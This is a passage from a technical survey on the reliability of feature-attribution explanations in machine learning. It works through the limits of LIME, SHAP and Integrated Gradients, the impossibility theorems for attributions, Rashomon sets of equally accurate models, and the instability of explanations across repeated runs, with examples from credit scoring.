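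They recommend choosing a method that would recover the black box's weights if the black box were linear. For continuous data, this favours the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME. That is good advice for someone who wants to know the effect of small changes. But for someone who wants to know how a customer differs from a baseline of zero, the right answer in the example above is 3 and 6, not 3 and 1.

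### What LIME's coefficients measure

LIME's surrogate is linear, so a linear black box should be an easy case for it. Garreau and von Luxburg worked out what LIME does in that case. LIME divides the values in each column of a table into four bins and records only whether an altered copy falls in the same bin as the applicant. In their analysis, each feature is normally distributed, and a copy at distance D has weight exp(−D²/2ν²), where ν is the width of the neighbourhood.

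For a model a₁x₁ + … + a_d x_d + b, they derive the coefficient that LIME gives each feature on average. Their formula can be rearranged into a simple form:

coefficient of feature j = aⱼ × (mⱼ − m′ⱼ)

Here mⱼ is the weighted average of the feature among copies inside the applicant's bin, and m′ⱼ is its weighted average among copies outside the bin. The coefficient is proportional to the model's slope aⱼ, so a feature that the model ignores gets a coefficient close to zero. With enough copies, the coefficients settle near these values, which limits the random variation between runs.

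The other factor depends on the bins and the width, not on the model. Garreau and von Luxburg tested LIME on the model 10x₁ − 10x₂, with eight other features that the model did not use. The two slopes are equally steep, but LIME gave coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1. When they reduced the width from 1 to 0.53, the coefficient of x₂ fell to zero but the coefficient of x₁ did not.

The formula shows how an important feature can receive a coefficient of zero. Suppose an applicant's income is half a standard deviation below average, which puts it in the second of the four bins. At a width of about 0.69 standard deviations, the copies with incomes below this bin offset those with incomes above it, so the average income outside the bin equals the average inside. The coefficient is then zero however strongly the model depends on income. It has the same sign as the slope at a slightly smaller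 width and the opposite sign at a slightly larger one. An applicant who reads the sign as advice about whether to earn more could therefore be misled by the choice of width.

LIME's line also gets the model's output for the applicant wrong. On average, it gives her the output that the model would give someone at the weighted average of her bins. If her income bin runs from 20,000 to 30,000 and she earns 21,000, that person may earn noticeably more than she does. Extra copies do not remove the error, because the line's inputs are only ones and zeros, which are the same for 21,000 and 29,000. The error is zero only if she is at the average or the errors from different features cancel.

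These formulas are exact only for linear models. On a non-linear model of Boston house prices, the coefficients roughly agreed with the theory. Garreau and von Luxburg expect LIME's faults to get worse as models become more complicated, but they do not prove it.

Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) found the same gap in their experiments, where LIME systematically failed to reproduce the output that it was explaining. Their own method forces the line to match the model at the applicant. They also measure relevance error, which is how much the model's output varies among inputs that the line treats as equivalent to the applicant. For a line that uses k yes-or-no features and matches the model at the applicant, they prove that

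relevance error ≤ (1 + e^−σ)ᵏ × average error over the neighbourhood

A larger σ tightens the neighbourhood around the applicant. With four features, the multiplier is 16 if all inputs count equally, but only about 1.7 if σ is 2. A small average error is therefore better evidence for an explanation when the neighbourhood is tight. Finding the line with the lowest relevance error is computationally intractable for neural networks in general, so Koriche and colleagues minimise the average error instead.

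### The same attribution for opposite slopes

Unlike a tangent, SHAP and Integrated Gradients take account of inputs far from the applicant, by comparing her with background data. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this can make the attributions useless for predicting what happens when a feature changes.

Their theorem covers every attribution method that satisfies completeness and linearity. Completeness is the rule introduced earlier for what the attributions must sum to. Linearity means that if a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's attribution must be the one it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

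For a model f with one feature, an input of 1 and a baseline of 0, completeness requires the feature's attribution to be f(1) − f(0). This is 1 for both f(x) = x and f(x) = 3x − 2x². But the slope at the input is 1 for the first model and −1 for the second, so raising the feature to 1.1 increases the first model's output to 1.1 and reduces the second model's output to 0.88. A user who sees only the attribution cannot tell whether raising the feature will increase or reduce the output.

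The construction is similar with more features. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution for the feature, a sufficiently rich class of models contains one with both. They keep the model fixed near the applicant and change it further away, which changes the average output on the background data and therefore the attribution. This requires a class rich enough to allow such changes, and some background data outside the applicant's neighbourhood. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size are rich enough, since they can form any function made of a few linear pieces. Linear models are not, and their attributions do reveal their slopes.

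They then treat the user as someone running a statistical test. The null hypothesis might be that the output rises with the feature, and the alternative that it falls. The user sees the attribution and rejects the null hypothesis with some probability. Specificity is the lowest probability of keeping the null hypothesis among all the models for which it is true. Sensitivity is the lowest probability of rejecting it among all the models for which the alternative is true. For any test based only on a complete and linear attribution, the theorem states that

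specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

No test that uses only the attribution has a better guarantee than guessing. The proof takes a rising model and a falling model with the same attribution. The test must reject both with the same probability p, so its specificity is at most 1 − p and its sensitivity is at most p. The two sum to at most 1, and tossing a coin already reaches that total with 0.5 for each.

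This guarantee concerns the worst case, and a bank's real model might not be that bad. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also calculate an average over a very simple family of models, axⁿ − x, where the coefficient a is drawn from a normal distribution. For an input of 1 and suitable background data, the attribution and the slope have different signs in between a quarter and a half of cases.

One could fairly defend SHAP by saying that the attribution of 1 is correct in both one-feature models, since the output is 1 higher than at the baseline, and that the mistake is to infer a slope from it. But people do make such inferences. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain entry requirements had no effect on its measure of patients' survival.

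### Tests on eight datasets

To test whether the problem arises in ordinary networks, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets, including one of credit applications, and three image datasets. They explained 20 test inputs per network. For each feature, they also made 20 copies of the input, changing the feature's value by up to a tenth of its range in either direction, and recorded the network's outputs.

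The recourse task was to predict whether increasing or decreasing a feature would raise the output more. The spurious-features task was to predict whether the output was unusually sensitive to a feature. In nearly every experiment, SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but on images every method was close to guessing.

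Both tasks concern small changes near the input, so they suit local methods better than methods that compare the input with a distant baseline. The results show that the problem identified in the theorem affects networks trained in the usual way as well as deliberately awkward models, but they do not show that SHAP misdescribes the difference from the baseline. The better results on tabular data may also be due to the simplicity of the models used there, as Bilodeau and colleagues suspect.

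The paper's alternative is to test the model directly by trying many values of a feature and checking whether the output changes. If there is a known limit on how fast the output can change, a large effect cannot be confined to a very narrow range of values, so enough random trials will probably find it. In the paper's example, the user wants to know whether changing a watermark of ten pixels by up to 5% can change the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 runs of the model detect such an effect with over 90% probability and never give a false alarm. For a single feature, about a dozen runs are enough.

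The number of model runs grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, so this does not work for a whole photograph. It works well for a question such as whether another 2,000 a year in income would have changed a loan decision, which a bank can answer with one run and no attribution.

### Shapley values in yes-or-no models

Other critics object to how Shapley values rank features. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) searched for counterexamples among Boolean classifiers, models whose features and output are all yes or no. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, proved that counterexamples also exist for larger numbers of features. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee the output, where minimal means that no feature can be dropped without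 losing that guarantee. All other features are irrelevant.

One of their functions could describe a bank's document check. The bank flags an application if it arrives online and exactly one of three documents is missing. It does not flag an applicant who applies online with all three documents. The documents guarantee this result however she applies, so they are relevant and applying online is irrelevant. If all combinations of the features are equally likely, the Shapley value is about −0.12 for each document and +0.17 for applying online, so the irrelevant feature has the largest value.

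This happens because Shapley values include comparisons with applicants who have different documents. Over all combinations of documents, the bank flags three-eighths of online applications and none of the others. Applying online therefore raises the average chance of a flag, even though it makes no difference to an applicant with all three documents. The signs of the values show that the documents counted against a flag and applying online counted towards one, but a program that ranks features by absolute value will put the wrong one, applying online, first.

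The sign of a Shapley value does not help when a relevant feature gets a value of zero. Suppose the bank judges new customers on income alone and existing customers on their repayment record alone. An existing customer with a good income and a good record gets a loan. Her record gets a Shapley value of 0.375 and her income gets 0.125. Her status as an existing customer gets exactly zero, although the model uses it to decide whether to judge her on income or on her record.

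Huang and Marques-Silva also prove lower limits on the number of such functions, but these limits are a poor guide to how common the problem is. With four features, at least 249 of the 65,536 possible functions give some irrelevant feature a non-zero value for at least one input. This limit is under 0.4% of the total, but it is loose, and the true share may be much higher.

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) gives better evidence of how often Shapley values are misleading, because it examines two decision trees that other people had published, one for diagnosing a disease and one for judging whether fruit is ripe. At least one irrelevant feature had a larger Shapley value than a relevant one for 151 of the 768 possible inputs to the first tree (19.7%) and 82 of the 486 to the second (16.8%). The calculation treated every combination of features as equally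 likely, so the rate among real patients could be different.

Huang and Marques-Silva reject the reply that Shapley values and relevance need not agree because they measure different things. They argue that a feature which is never needed to keep or change an output should have no importance, and they support this by proving that the smallest sets of changes that alter an output never include an irrelevant feature. Shapley values are still valid as averages over comparisons, but they are a poor answer for people who want to know what determined their own result, as people who receive explanations often do.

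Other work keeps Shapley's formula but changes its input, v(S). *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) and *The Explanation Game* (2025) both trace the faults to the choice of v(S), which in SHAP is the model's average output when the features in S are known. For example, v(S) could instead be 1 if the features in S guarantee the output and 0 otherwise. In the document check, each document would then get one-third and applying online would get zero, as the critics would want. But these scores no longer measure how far a feature moves a probability, and checking for a guarantee can be very hard in a large model.

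The critics still object to the usual scores. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes the use of Shapley values in explainable AI as a prime example of a provable lack of rigour. The proposed repair supports a narrower conclusion, that Shapley's formula is only as suitable as the v(S) chosen for it.

### Questions that a local method answers correctly

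Local methods answer some questions exactly. The gradient is exact for very small changes, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it always distinguishes a sensitive feature from an insensitive one if the changes are small enough. SHAP and Integrated Gradients lack this guarantee. Once the background data are specified, exactly computed SHAP values divide the difference between the applicant's output and the average output according to Shapley's rule. If the features do not interact, each value is the feature's contribution to this applicant's output minus its average contribution.

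*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) examines whether explaining a single prediction tells the reader anything about other inputs. It calls an explanation informative if, on a random sample of inputs, the explanation rules out some behaviour that the prediction alone would allow. The paper assumes that the reader knows only what class of models the black box belongs to.

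A gradient is not informative for differentiable models in general. A model could follow a straight line almost everywhere but have a tiny wiggle at the applicant's position, and the gradient would then describe the wiggle. The gradient becomes informative if the reader knows limits on how steep the slopes are and how fast they change. Similarly, SHAP values are informative for decision trees with a known maximum depth but not for trees of unlimited depth. Even if the features in a tree of unlimited depth don't interact, the reader may learn exactly what an income of 21,000 added to the score and still know nothing about what 22,000 would add.

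Rules and counterfactuals can do better because they can cover a whole region. A rule with no exceptions, such as "the bank refuses everyone with an income under 20,000 and debts over 15,000", is informative for trees of any depth. A rule with a precision of 99% is informative only if the reader also knows that the tree is shallow, because the exceptions could be anywhere in the region. A counterfactual is an altered input that gets a different decision. If it is the nearest one, the reader knows that every closer input gets the same decision as the applicant. Most software searches for counterfactuals in a way that does not guarantee finding the nearest one.

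Günther and colleagues conjecture that a model can have useful local explanations for all inputs only if it is already simple, and they prove a version of this for tabular data. Their definition of usefulness is stricter than some applicants need. Under it, information about a single other input does not count as useful, because a random sample would almost never include that input. But an applicant can act on learning that the model would have approved her with debts of exactly 4,000 and everything else the same. She cannot assume that the model would also approve her with debts of 3,900, so the bank should run the model on that figure too.

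## Mathematical results on many equally accurate models

Each result above concerns a single, fixed model. The Rashomon effect adds another problem, because a correct explanation of one accurate model can be wrong for another equally accurate model.

### Breiman's competing equations

Breiman (2001) described this problem in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*. Suppose an analyst has 30 variables and wants the best linear equation that uses five of them. There are about 140,000 sets of five to choose from, and usually many of them give an error within 1% of the lowest. Breiman writes out three possible equations, and only variable 8 appears in more than one, with a coefficient of −0.6 in one equation and −13.2 in another. Each equation implies a different answer about which variables matter, and comparing their accuracy does not show which answer is right.

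Breiman had seen the same thing with other kinds of model. Removing a random 2–3% of the data could give him a very different decision tree with almost the same test error. He trained a small neural network 100 times on data with three inputs, changing only the random starting weights, and got 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. Rudin (2025) writes in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that this means statisticians cannot determine which model generated the data.

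His most instructive example uses records of 155 hepatitis patients, which list 19 variables for each patient and whether the patient survived. An earlier analyst had identified variables 6, 12, 14 and 19 as important. The statisticians Persi Diaconis and Bradley Efron then repeated a similar selection on 500 random resamples of the data, and none of the four variables was selected in more than 60% of them. They concluded that nobody should take the original selection too seriously.

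Breiman fitted a random forest, a large collection of randomised decision trees that vote on the answer. It ranked variables 12 and 17 highest. Either one alone gave an error rate of 14.3%, and using both did no better because the two are highly correlated. Diaconis and Efron had listed the variables selected in ten of their resamples, and seven of the ten included 12 or 17. The choice between the two was much less stable than the selection of at least one of them.

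Breiman concluded that more accurate models give more reliable information about the mechanism behind the data. The hepatitis records support this only in part. Logistic regression, which was less accurate than the forest, pointed to variables 7 and 11. A model with just those two had an error rate of 22.9%, worse than the 20.6% from predicting that everyone survives. Accuracy therefore helped to find the right pair, variables 12 and 17, but could not show which of them has more to do with the disease, because each predicts survival equally well.

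### Two features that stand in for each other

A small example shows how this happens. Let x₁ and x₂ be features with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.95, and let the target be their mean, y = (x₁ + x₂)/2. A model that simply outputs x₁ is off by (x₁ − x₂)/2, so its expected squared error is

E(x₁ − x₂)²/4 = (1 + 1 − 2 × 0.95)/4 = 0.025

The model that outputs x₂ has the same error, and both models are accurate because this error is small relative to the target's variance of 0.975. But SHAP attributes one model's predictions entirely to x₁ and the other's entirely to x₂. Both attributions are exactly right, because each model uses only the feature it outputs.

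Many more good models lie between these two. If a model gives weight w to x₁ and 1 − w to x₂, and the features have correlation ρ, its squared error is 2(1 − ρ)(w − ½)². When ρ is 0.95, the error is at most 0.025 for every w from 0 to 1. If the features were uncorrelated, the error would stay within that limit only for w between 0.39 and 0.61, so every good model of this form would use both features.

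The models "x₁" and "x₂" do disagree about some people, such as someone with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, for whom they output 1 and −1. But such a person will almost never appear in the data, because a gap of 2 between the features is more than six times the gap's standard deviation. The data therefore contain very little evidence about what happens when one feature changes and the other doesn't, which someone needs to know to divide the credit between the two features.

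### A range of importance

If good models rely on a feature to different degrees, an analyst can report the whole range. Fisher and colleagues measure how much a model f relies on a feature by scrambling it, which means giving each person the value of another person chosen at random:

reliance of f = loss with the feature scrambled / normal loss

A reliance of 1 means that scrambling the feature does not change the loss, and a reliance of 2 means that scrambling doubles it. The next step is to find the lowest and highest reliance among all models in the Rashomon set. If the highest is low, no good model relies much on the feature, and analysts can drop it with little loss of accuracy. If the lowest is high, every good model in the class depends on the feature, whatever algorithm produced the model.

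To apply this to the example, suppose the target also contains random noise with variance 0.1, so that the best model has a loss of 0.1. With a tolerance of 0.025, the good linear models have these reliances on x₁:

| | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Best model | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Lowest among good models | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| Highest among good models | 6.5 | 16.6 |

An analyst who examined only the best model would get the same answer in both columns, but the range shows that when the correlation is high, a good model may ignore x₁ or depend on it almost entirely.

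The range for x₂ is identical. Scrambling x₁ and x₂ together gives a range of about 14 to 21, so every good linear model depends heavily on the pair, though someone reading the two separate ranges might conclude that a good model can ignore both features. *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations* (Hancox-Li, 2020) cites a similar trade-off in data on reoffending, where Dong and Rudin found that good models that relied more on race relied less on criminal history, and vice versa.

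Limited data widen the range further. The analyst knows each model's loss only on a sample, and must allow for good models that happened to do badly on it. To be reasonably sure of including the models at the ends of the range, Fisher and colleagues add this to the tolerance:

2B √( ln(3/δ) / 2n )

Here n is the number of cases, δ is the accepted risk of error, and B is the largest possible difference between a model's loss and the reference model's loss on a single case. With B = 1 and a 5% risk, the amount added is 0.09 for 1,000 cases and 0.009 for 100,000. Fisher and colleagues say intervals based on their bounds are too wide to be practical, and in their applications they estimate sampling error by resampling the data.

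They used the method to study COMPAS, the secret risk score. They looked at a broad class of flexible models that predict COMPAS scores fairly accurately, and concluded that race, sex and stand-ins for them are probably not the dominant factors in the score. This conclusion assumes that at least one of these models relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS does. That assumption could be false, but it is much weaker than assuming that a particular surrogate uses the same features as COMPAS, the mistake that Rudin warned against.

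### Why no single ranking fits models that disagree

People often want a ranking of features by importance rather than a set of ranges. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that if good models disagree, no ranking can be faithful to each good model, the same for all of them, and total. A ranking is faithful here if it never puts a feature above another to which the model gives more credit. It is total if it orders every pair of features, with no ties.

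Suppose model f gives more credit to income than to debts, and model g gives more to debts. A total ranking used for both models must put one of the two features higher, so it is unfaithful to g if it puts income higher and to f if it puts debts higher.

Caraker and colleagues checked their version with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. They define faithfulness more strictly than the proof above, requiring a ranking to put income above debts whenever the model gives income more credit. Under that definition a tie is unfaithful to both f and g, so allowing ties does not solve the problem. Their solution, reporting ties, makes sense only under the weaker definition.

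The theorem assumes that good models with opposite rankings exist. A symmetry argument shows when they must. Suppose that swapping x₁ and x₂ leaves the joint distribution of the features and the target unchanged, as in the worked example, and that for every model f(x₁, x₂), the class also contains f(x₂, x₁). If a model in the Rashomon set gives x₁ more credit, the swapped model gives x₂ more credit. The swapped model has the same loss because the distribution is symmetric, so it is also in the Rashomon set.

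This argument doesn't require the features to be correlated. With uncorrelated features, 0.51x₁ + 0.49x₂ and 0.49x₁ + 0.51x₂ are also good models with opposite rankings. But their attributions are almost the same, and neither would badly mislead anyone. The theorem applies equally to this pair and to the models "x₁" and "x₂", because a ranking discards the size of the difference. When features are correlated, good models can differ greatly.

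Real features are rarely perfectly interchangeable, but when two are highly correlated, a model can reverse their order of importance with little increase in error, even if one really does have a larger effect. If the target is 0.6x₁ + 0.4x₂, the model 0.4x₁ + 0.6x₂ has a squared error of only 0.004 at a correlation of 0.95, compared with 0.08 if the features are uncorrelated.

Such models can exist without a bank ever training them. For example, ordinary linear regression returns the same model every time on the same data. Caraker and colleagues argue that if training involves randomness and treats interchangeable features alike, every ranking of those features is equally likely. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets, so the problem also occurs outside artificial examples.

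### Predicted and measured attribution ratios

Caraker and colleagues also try to predict how unequal the credit will be in gradient boosting, which fits each new decision tree to the errors left by the trees before it. If the first tree splits on x₁, it captures much of the signal that x₁ and x₂ share. The part of x₂ that x₁ does not predict has a variance of 1 − ρ². Assuming that later splits follow the remaining signal and that attributions are proportional to the number of splits, they predict that x₁ will get 1/(1 − ρ²) times as much credit as x₂.

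To test this, they trained models made of 100 trees on artificial data with two groups of five correlated features, using 30 random seeds for each setting. A tree's depth is the largest number of splits between its top and an answer.

| Correlation | Predicted ratio | One-split trees | Depth 3 | Depth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.10 | 1.28 | 1.19 | 2.23 |
| 0.7 | 1.96 | 1.42 | 1.24 | 2.28 |
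| 0.95 | 10.26 | 2.16 | 1.32 | 2.62 |

The measured ratios are about a quarter of the prediction or less at a correlation of 0.95, but all are higher than predicted at 0.3. The measurements are split counts, not SHAP values, so they do not test the assumption that the two are proportional.

Part of the explanation is that splitting a normally distributed feature into high and low values captures at most 2/π (about 64%) of its variance, which leaves some of the shared signal for later trees to find in either feature. Caraker and colleagues therefore change the formula to 1/(1 − αρ²). With α = 0.60, it gives a ratio of 2.18 for one-split trees at a correlation of 0.95, very close to the measured value, but they chose α to fit these measurements. For trees of depth 3, α has to be 0.30, and the formula does not fit trees of depth 10 well. They describe their quantitative results as order-of-magnitude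 predictions, but the original formula seems less accurate than that at high correlations. The impossibility theorem is unaffected because it depends only on opposite rankings, not on a particular ratio.

The training method also affects how credit is divided among correlated features. The lasso, a form of linear regression that sets many weights to zero, tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. A random forest trains its trees separately, so different trees can start with different features, and the credit evens out across those features as the number of trees grows. This fits Breiman's hepatitis forest, which ranked both variables 12 and 17 highly, whereas a variable-selection procedure would tend to keep only one.

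### What the disagreement undermines

An explanation can still be faithful to its own model. The models "x₁" and "x₂" work differently, so faithful explanations of them should differ. A method that gave both the same attributions would be more stable but wrong about at least one of them.

Models trained with different random seeds may differ in how much they actually rely on a feature, which Caraker and colleagues sometimes overlook. They discuss audits that use SHAP to find out whether a model relies on a stand-in for race, such as a postcode, when the stand-in is correlated with a legitimate feature of similar importance. Two auditors who train the same type of model with different seeds may reach opposite conclusions, so the paper likens the result to a coin flip that does not depend on the model's actual reliance. But both auditors can be right about the models they examined, because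 one model may rely on the postcode more than the other. If a bank gives an auditor the model it uses, the existence of other models does not make the finding random.

However, the finding may not apply to the bank's next model. Suppose the bank uses "x₁" and tells an applicant to improve x₁. She improves x₁ but leaves x₂ unchanged, and by the time she reapplies, the bank has retrained and is using "x₂". The advice was correct when she got it, but it no longer helps her. The bank may see no reason to warn her, because the new model is just as accurate.

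Inferences from the model to the world are even weaker. The philosopher Hancox-Li argues that agreement across models matters to the extent that an explanation is meant to reveal real patterns. An engineer can check one model's calculations without considering other models, but a doctor who wants to learn about a disease needs to consider them, because a variable that is unimportant in one good model may be important in another.

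Hancox-Li draws on a long tradition in the philosophy of science, according to which a result reached by several independent methods is wrong only if all of them are wrong. Three independent methods that each have a one-in-five chance of error would all be wrong 1 time in 125. But models in a Rashomon set usually learn from the same data. If a bank has repayment records only for the applicants it approved, every model it trains lacks such records for the applicants it refused, so the models' agreement is weak evidence about those applicants. Hancox-Li leaves open how far such models count as independent. Disagreement among good models is therefore stronger evidence than agreement, because it shows that the data have not settled the question, whereas the models may agree only because they share an error.

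McCormick (2026), in *Position*, explains why even unlimited data of the same kind may not be enough to decide between theories. In the 19th century, foul air predicted outbreaks of disease, and cleaning up foul places often improved health. Both facts fitted the theory that bad air causes disease and the theory that germs do. More records of smells and deaths would not have shown which theory was right. New evidence did, by separating the smell from exposure to particular microbes.

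The two features in the worked example could also be two credit bureaus' estimates of an applicant's income. Averaging them would probably give the best prediction, and with enough data every good model might come close to the average. But persuading one bureau to correct its estimate would not make the applicant more likely to repay. McCormick argues that claims about mechanisms need explicit assumptions, experiments or data from new settings, or else an account of the explanations that remain possible.

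Hancox-Li points out that a refused applicant tends to take an explanation as a justification. If a hundred equally good models would have refused her for different reasons, giving her only one as "the" reason leaves out something important, even if it is accurate. This is a fair complaint, but it can be met by adding a sentence about the other models. The reason itself doesn't need to change, because only one model made the decision.

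A more serious worry is that an organisation can choose the model whose explanation looks best. It might pick one that gives little weight to race or gender, even though many similar models give them more. Rudin welcomes experts' freedom to choose among good models, but Hancox-Li replies that the benefit depends on trusting experts to choose based on what they know about the world, not on what suits their employer. Checking the explanation's faithfulness would not catch this abuse, because the explanation would accurately describe the chosen model.

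### Averaging over models

Breiman suggested combining many models as a possible fix. He cited a study of toxic chemicals that combined logistic regressions, each using four of 15 variables. The combination was more accurate and more stable than a single four-variable model. Because the combination itself made the predictions, an explanation of it would have described the model in use.

Caraker and colleagues average only the explanations and leave the bank's own model unchanged. Their method, DASH, trains perhaps 25 models with different random seeds, finds the average size of each feature's SHAP values in each model, and then averages these figures over the models. For an equal mixture of "x₁" and "x₂", DASH gives the two features equal importance. This reasonably describes what models trained on these data tend to use, but it is false of either model on its own.

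Caraker and colleagues imagine a lender whose models differ on whether income or the debt-to-income ratio matters more. They recommend telling the applicant that the two are "jointly the primary risk factors". If the lender's actual model ignores the debt-to-income ratio, that statement is stable but untrue. They do distinguish explaining one model from explaining what a class of models learns, and for finding faults in a model already in use, they advise reporting its own SHAP values with a warning.

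A bank could avoid the mismatch by using the averaged model to make its decisions. *Partial Order in Chaos* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2021) cites a result of Shaikhina and colleagues that, for attribution methods that are linear in the model, such as SHAP, the average of the models' attributions equals the attribution of the average model. The averaged explanation would then be faithful to the model that made the decision. This works only if the bank keeps the attributions' signs when averaging them, but DASH removes the signs first.

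Averaging alone doesn't produce ties either. Even if two features are perfectly interchangeable, one will still come out slightly ahead in an average over 25 models, and the other is just as likely to come out ahead in an average over another 25. Someone has to decide how small a gap counts as a tie, and Caraker and colleagues use a standard significance test.

When two features differ only slightly in importance, it can take an average over many models to rank them correctly. In data on breast cancer, two measurements of the size of cell nuclei have a correlation of 0.98 and average importances of 0.940 and 0.901. Pairs of single models ranked them in opposite orders 44.8% of the time. Pairs of averages did so 45.2% of the time with ten models in each average, and 29.8% with 25. Caraker and colleagues report no reversals with 50, but they had trained only 50 models, so there was no different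 average to compare. Their formula requires about 120 models for this pair.

DASH discards the order of features within a correlated group. Caraker and colleagues calculate this loss as log₂(m!) bits for m interchangeable features, which is 1 bit for two features and about 7 for five. They argue that little is lost because the order would change with retraining. That is true for someone studying the data, but the order is still a fact about the model the bank is using.

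### Keeping only what all good models share

Laberge and colleagues take the more cautious approach of keeping a statement such as "income matters more than age" only if it holds for every model in the Rashomon set. The result is a partial order, a ranking that leaves some pairs of features unordered.

They illustrate it with five neural networks trained on an artificial problem with four features. The target treats x₁ and x₂ in the same way and does not depend on x₄. At the chosen input, x₁ and x₂ are equal, and the target depends less on x₃ than on either of them. The networks' typical errors were between 0.47 and 0.62, small compared with the target's standard deviation of 4.91. The averaged SHAP values were 3.90 for x₁ and 4.65 for x₂, so the average ranked x₂ first although the two features matter equally in the true formula. Averaging the networks' rankings gave the same order, with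 a consensus score of 0.87 out of 1 for both features. Four networks ranked x₂ first, and the exception was the second most accurate of the five.

The partial order leaves x₁ and x₂ unordered. It puts both above x₃, and x₃ above x₄, because all five networks agree on those relations. Laberge and colleagues prove that every relation in their partial order also holds in the rankings that the two averaging methods produce. The averages therefore add relations, which at least one good model contradicts.

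Each comparison in a partial order is true of every model in the set. If the bank's model has a loss within the tolerance, the partial order therefore cannot contradict the attributions of the model that refused the applicant, whereas an average can. But it may omit the comparison she cares about. It would not rank "x₁" against "x₂", for example, and the bank would have to examine its own model to tell her which feature matters more.

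A missing relation between two features means only that the good models order them differently. The features need not be equally important in any one model. For example, "x₁" and "x₂" each give all the importance to one feature and none to the other. Laberge and colleagues suggest that people could treat unordered features as equally important and use background knowledge to choose between them, but readers who do this can misinterpret the missing relation. A looser tolerance also removes relations, because it admits more models and one model with a different order is enough to remove a relation.

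Finding out what all good models share is hard in practice. Laberge and colleagues have methods for linear and additive models, kernel ridge regression (a flexible relative of linear regression) and random forests, but not for the full set of good neural networks. Li, Barnard and Deng (2024), in *Practical Attribution Guidance for Rashomon Sets*, note that ten yes-or-no features allow more than 9 × 10²⁰ decision trees of depth 4. Researchers can list all the good models in some simple classes, such as sparse decision trees, but for most classes they can only take a sample. Adding a good model that the sample missed could widen a range of importance or remove a relation from a partial order, but it could never narrow the range or add a relation. Samples therefore tend to make good models look more alike than they are.

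## Experiments that repeat an explanation or slightly change the input

An explanation can also change while the model stays the same, because LIME and the general-purpose versions of SHAP rely on random samples. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) calls LIME unstable by design, since each run draws new altered copies of the input. Running the method again on the same input is the simplest way to see how much the explanation varies.

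### Rerunning LIME

In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) trained a forest of 500 decision trees to tell malignant from benign breast tumours using 30 measurements. It classified about 95% of new cases correctly. They then ran LIME on one case 100 times, with 1,000 altered copies per run, and recorded the five features it selected each time. Only three features appeared in every list. In a set of 20 runs on one case, the top two features were always the same, but their order varied, and 39% of pairs of runs disagreed about which came first.

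Sampling noise is part of the cause. If two features are about equally important, some random samples will favour one and some the other. LIME often selects features with the lasso, which makes this worse. The lasso adds features to the linear model one at a time, each time choosing the one most correlated with the linear model's remaining error. A tiny difference in correlation can therefore decide whether a feature appears in the explanation, and each choice changes the remaining error used to choose the next feature.

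*GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) reports that the weights cause a further problem on images. A typical altered copy has half of the image's patches switched off. At the default width of 0.25, each missing patch multiplies the copy's weight by e⁻¹⁶, or about one ten-millionth. For an image with 20 patches, a typical copy has a weight of around 10⁻⁷⁰, and only one copy in 50,000 has fewer than two patches missing. LIME also applies a penalty that pulls every coefficient towards zero. When the copies carry almost no weight, the penalty dominates, so all the coefficients end up close to zero and their order is largely random.

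Tan and colleagues measured the overlap between lists of features with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of features in both lists by the number in at least one. For one image, the lists from two runs of LIME had an index below 0.4, even when each run used 16,384 copies of the image.

### Five runs of SHAP for each applicant

Hwang and colleagues tested SHAP more broadly, using one random seed (a number that fixes a program's random choices) for training the model and another for drawing SHAP's background rows. Changing only the second seed gives several explanations of the same prediction by the same model.

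They used four datasets and five types of model, from single decision trees to neural networks. Each explanation used 100 background rows, as is common in SHAP's official tutorials. They ran each explanation with five seeds and compared all ten pairs of runs. The results below are for the FT-Transformer, a neural network designed for tabular data.

| Dataset | Cases explained | Leading feature differs between two runs | Leading feature differs somewhere in five runs | Top three features differ between two runs |
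|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 198 | 4.4% | 8.1% | 28% |
| Diabetes | 79 | 5.9% | 11.4% | 30% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 9,000 | 42.9% | 67.7% | 49% |

On a fourth dataset, about income in Virginia, the top three features differed in 24% of pairs. Hwang and colleagues also tried medical records with 278 features and limited each explanation to ten of them. The leading feature differed in 34–38% of pairs, and the top three differed in about 80%.

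The variation on Give Me Some Credit probably comes from the background rows, because the dataset has only ten features and SHAP could evaluate all 1,024 subsets of them. German Credit has 16 features, so SHAP also had to sample the subsets, and the seed did not control that sampling. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of the background rows from that of the subset sampling on German Credit. When Hwang and colleagues changed the training seed instead, the explanations generally varied more than with new background rows on the two small datasets, and less on the two large ones.

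An explanation can be unstable even when the prediction is confident. The model gave Alice, the refused applicant whose two runs had no top-three feature in common, a 94% probability of being a bad risk. Across five runs, the attribution for her existing credit lines ranged from 0.004 to 0.084, and its rank from eleventh to second. No feature was in her top three in more than three runs. But Alice is an extreme case. The median applicant in the same dataset had three features that were in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

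### Why the distance measure showed no problem

Hwang and colleagues also measured the Euclidean distance between two lists of attributions. The share of pairs whose distance was above the threshold for concern rounded to 0% on every dataset.

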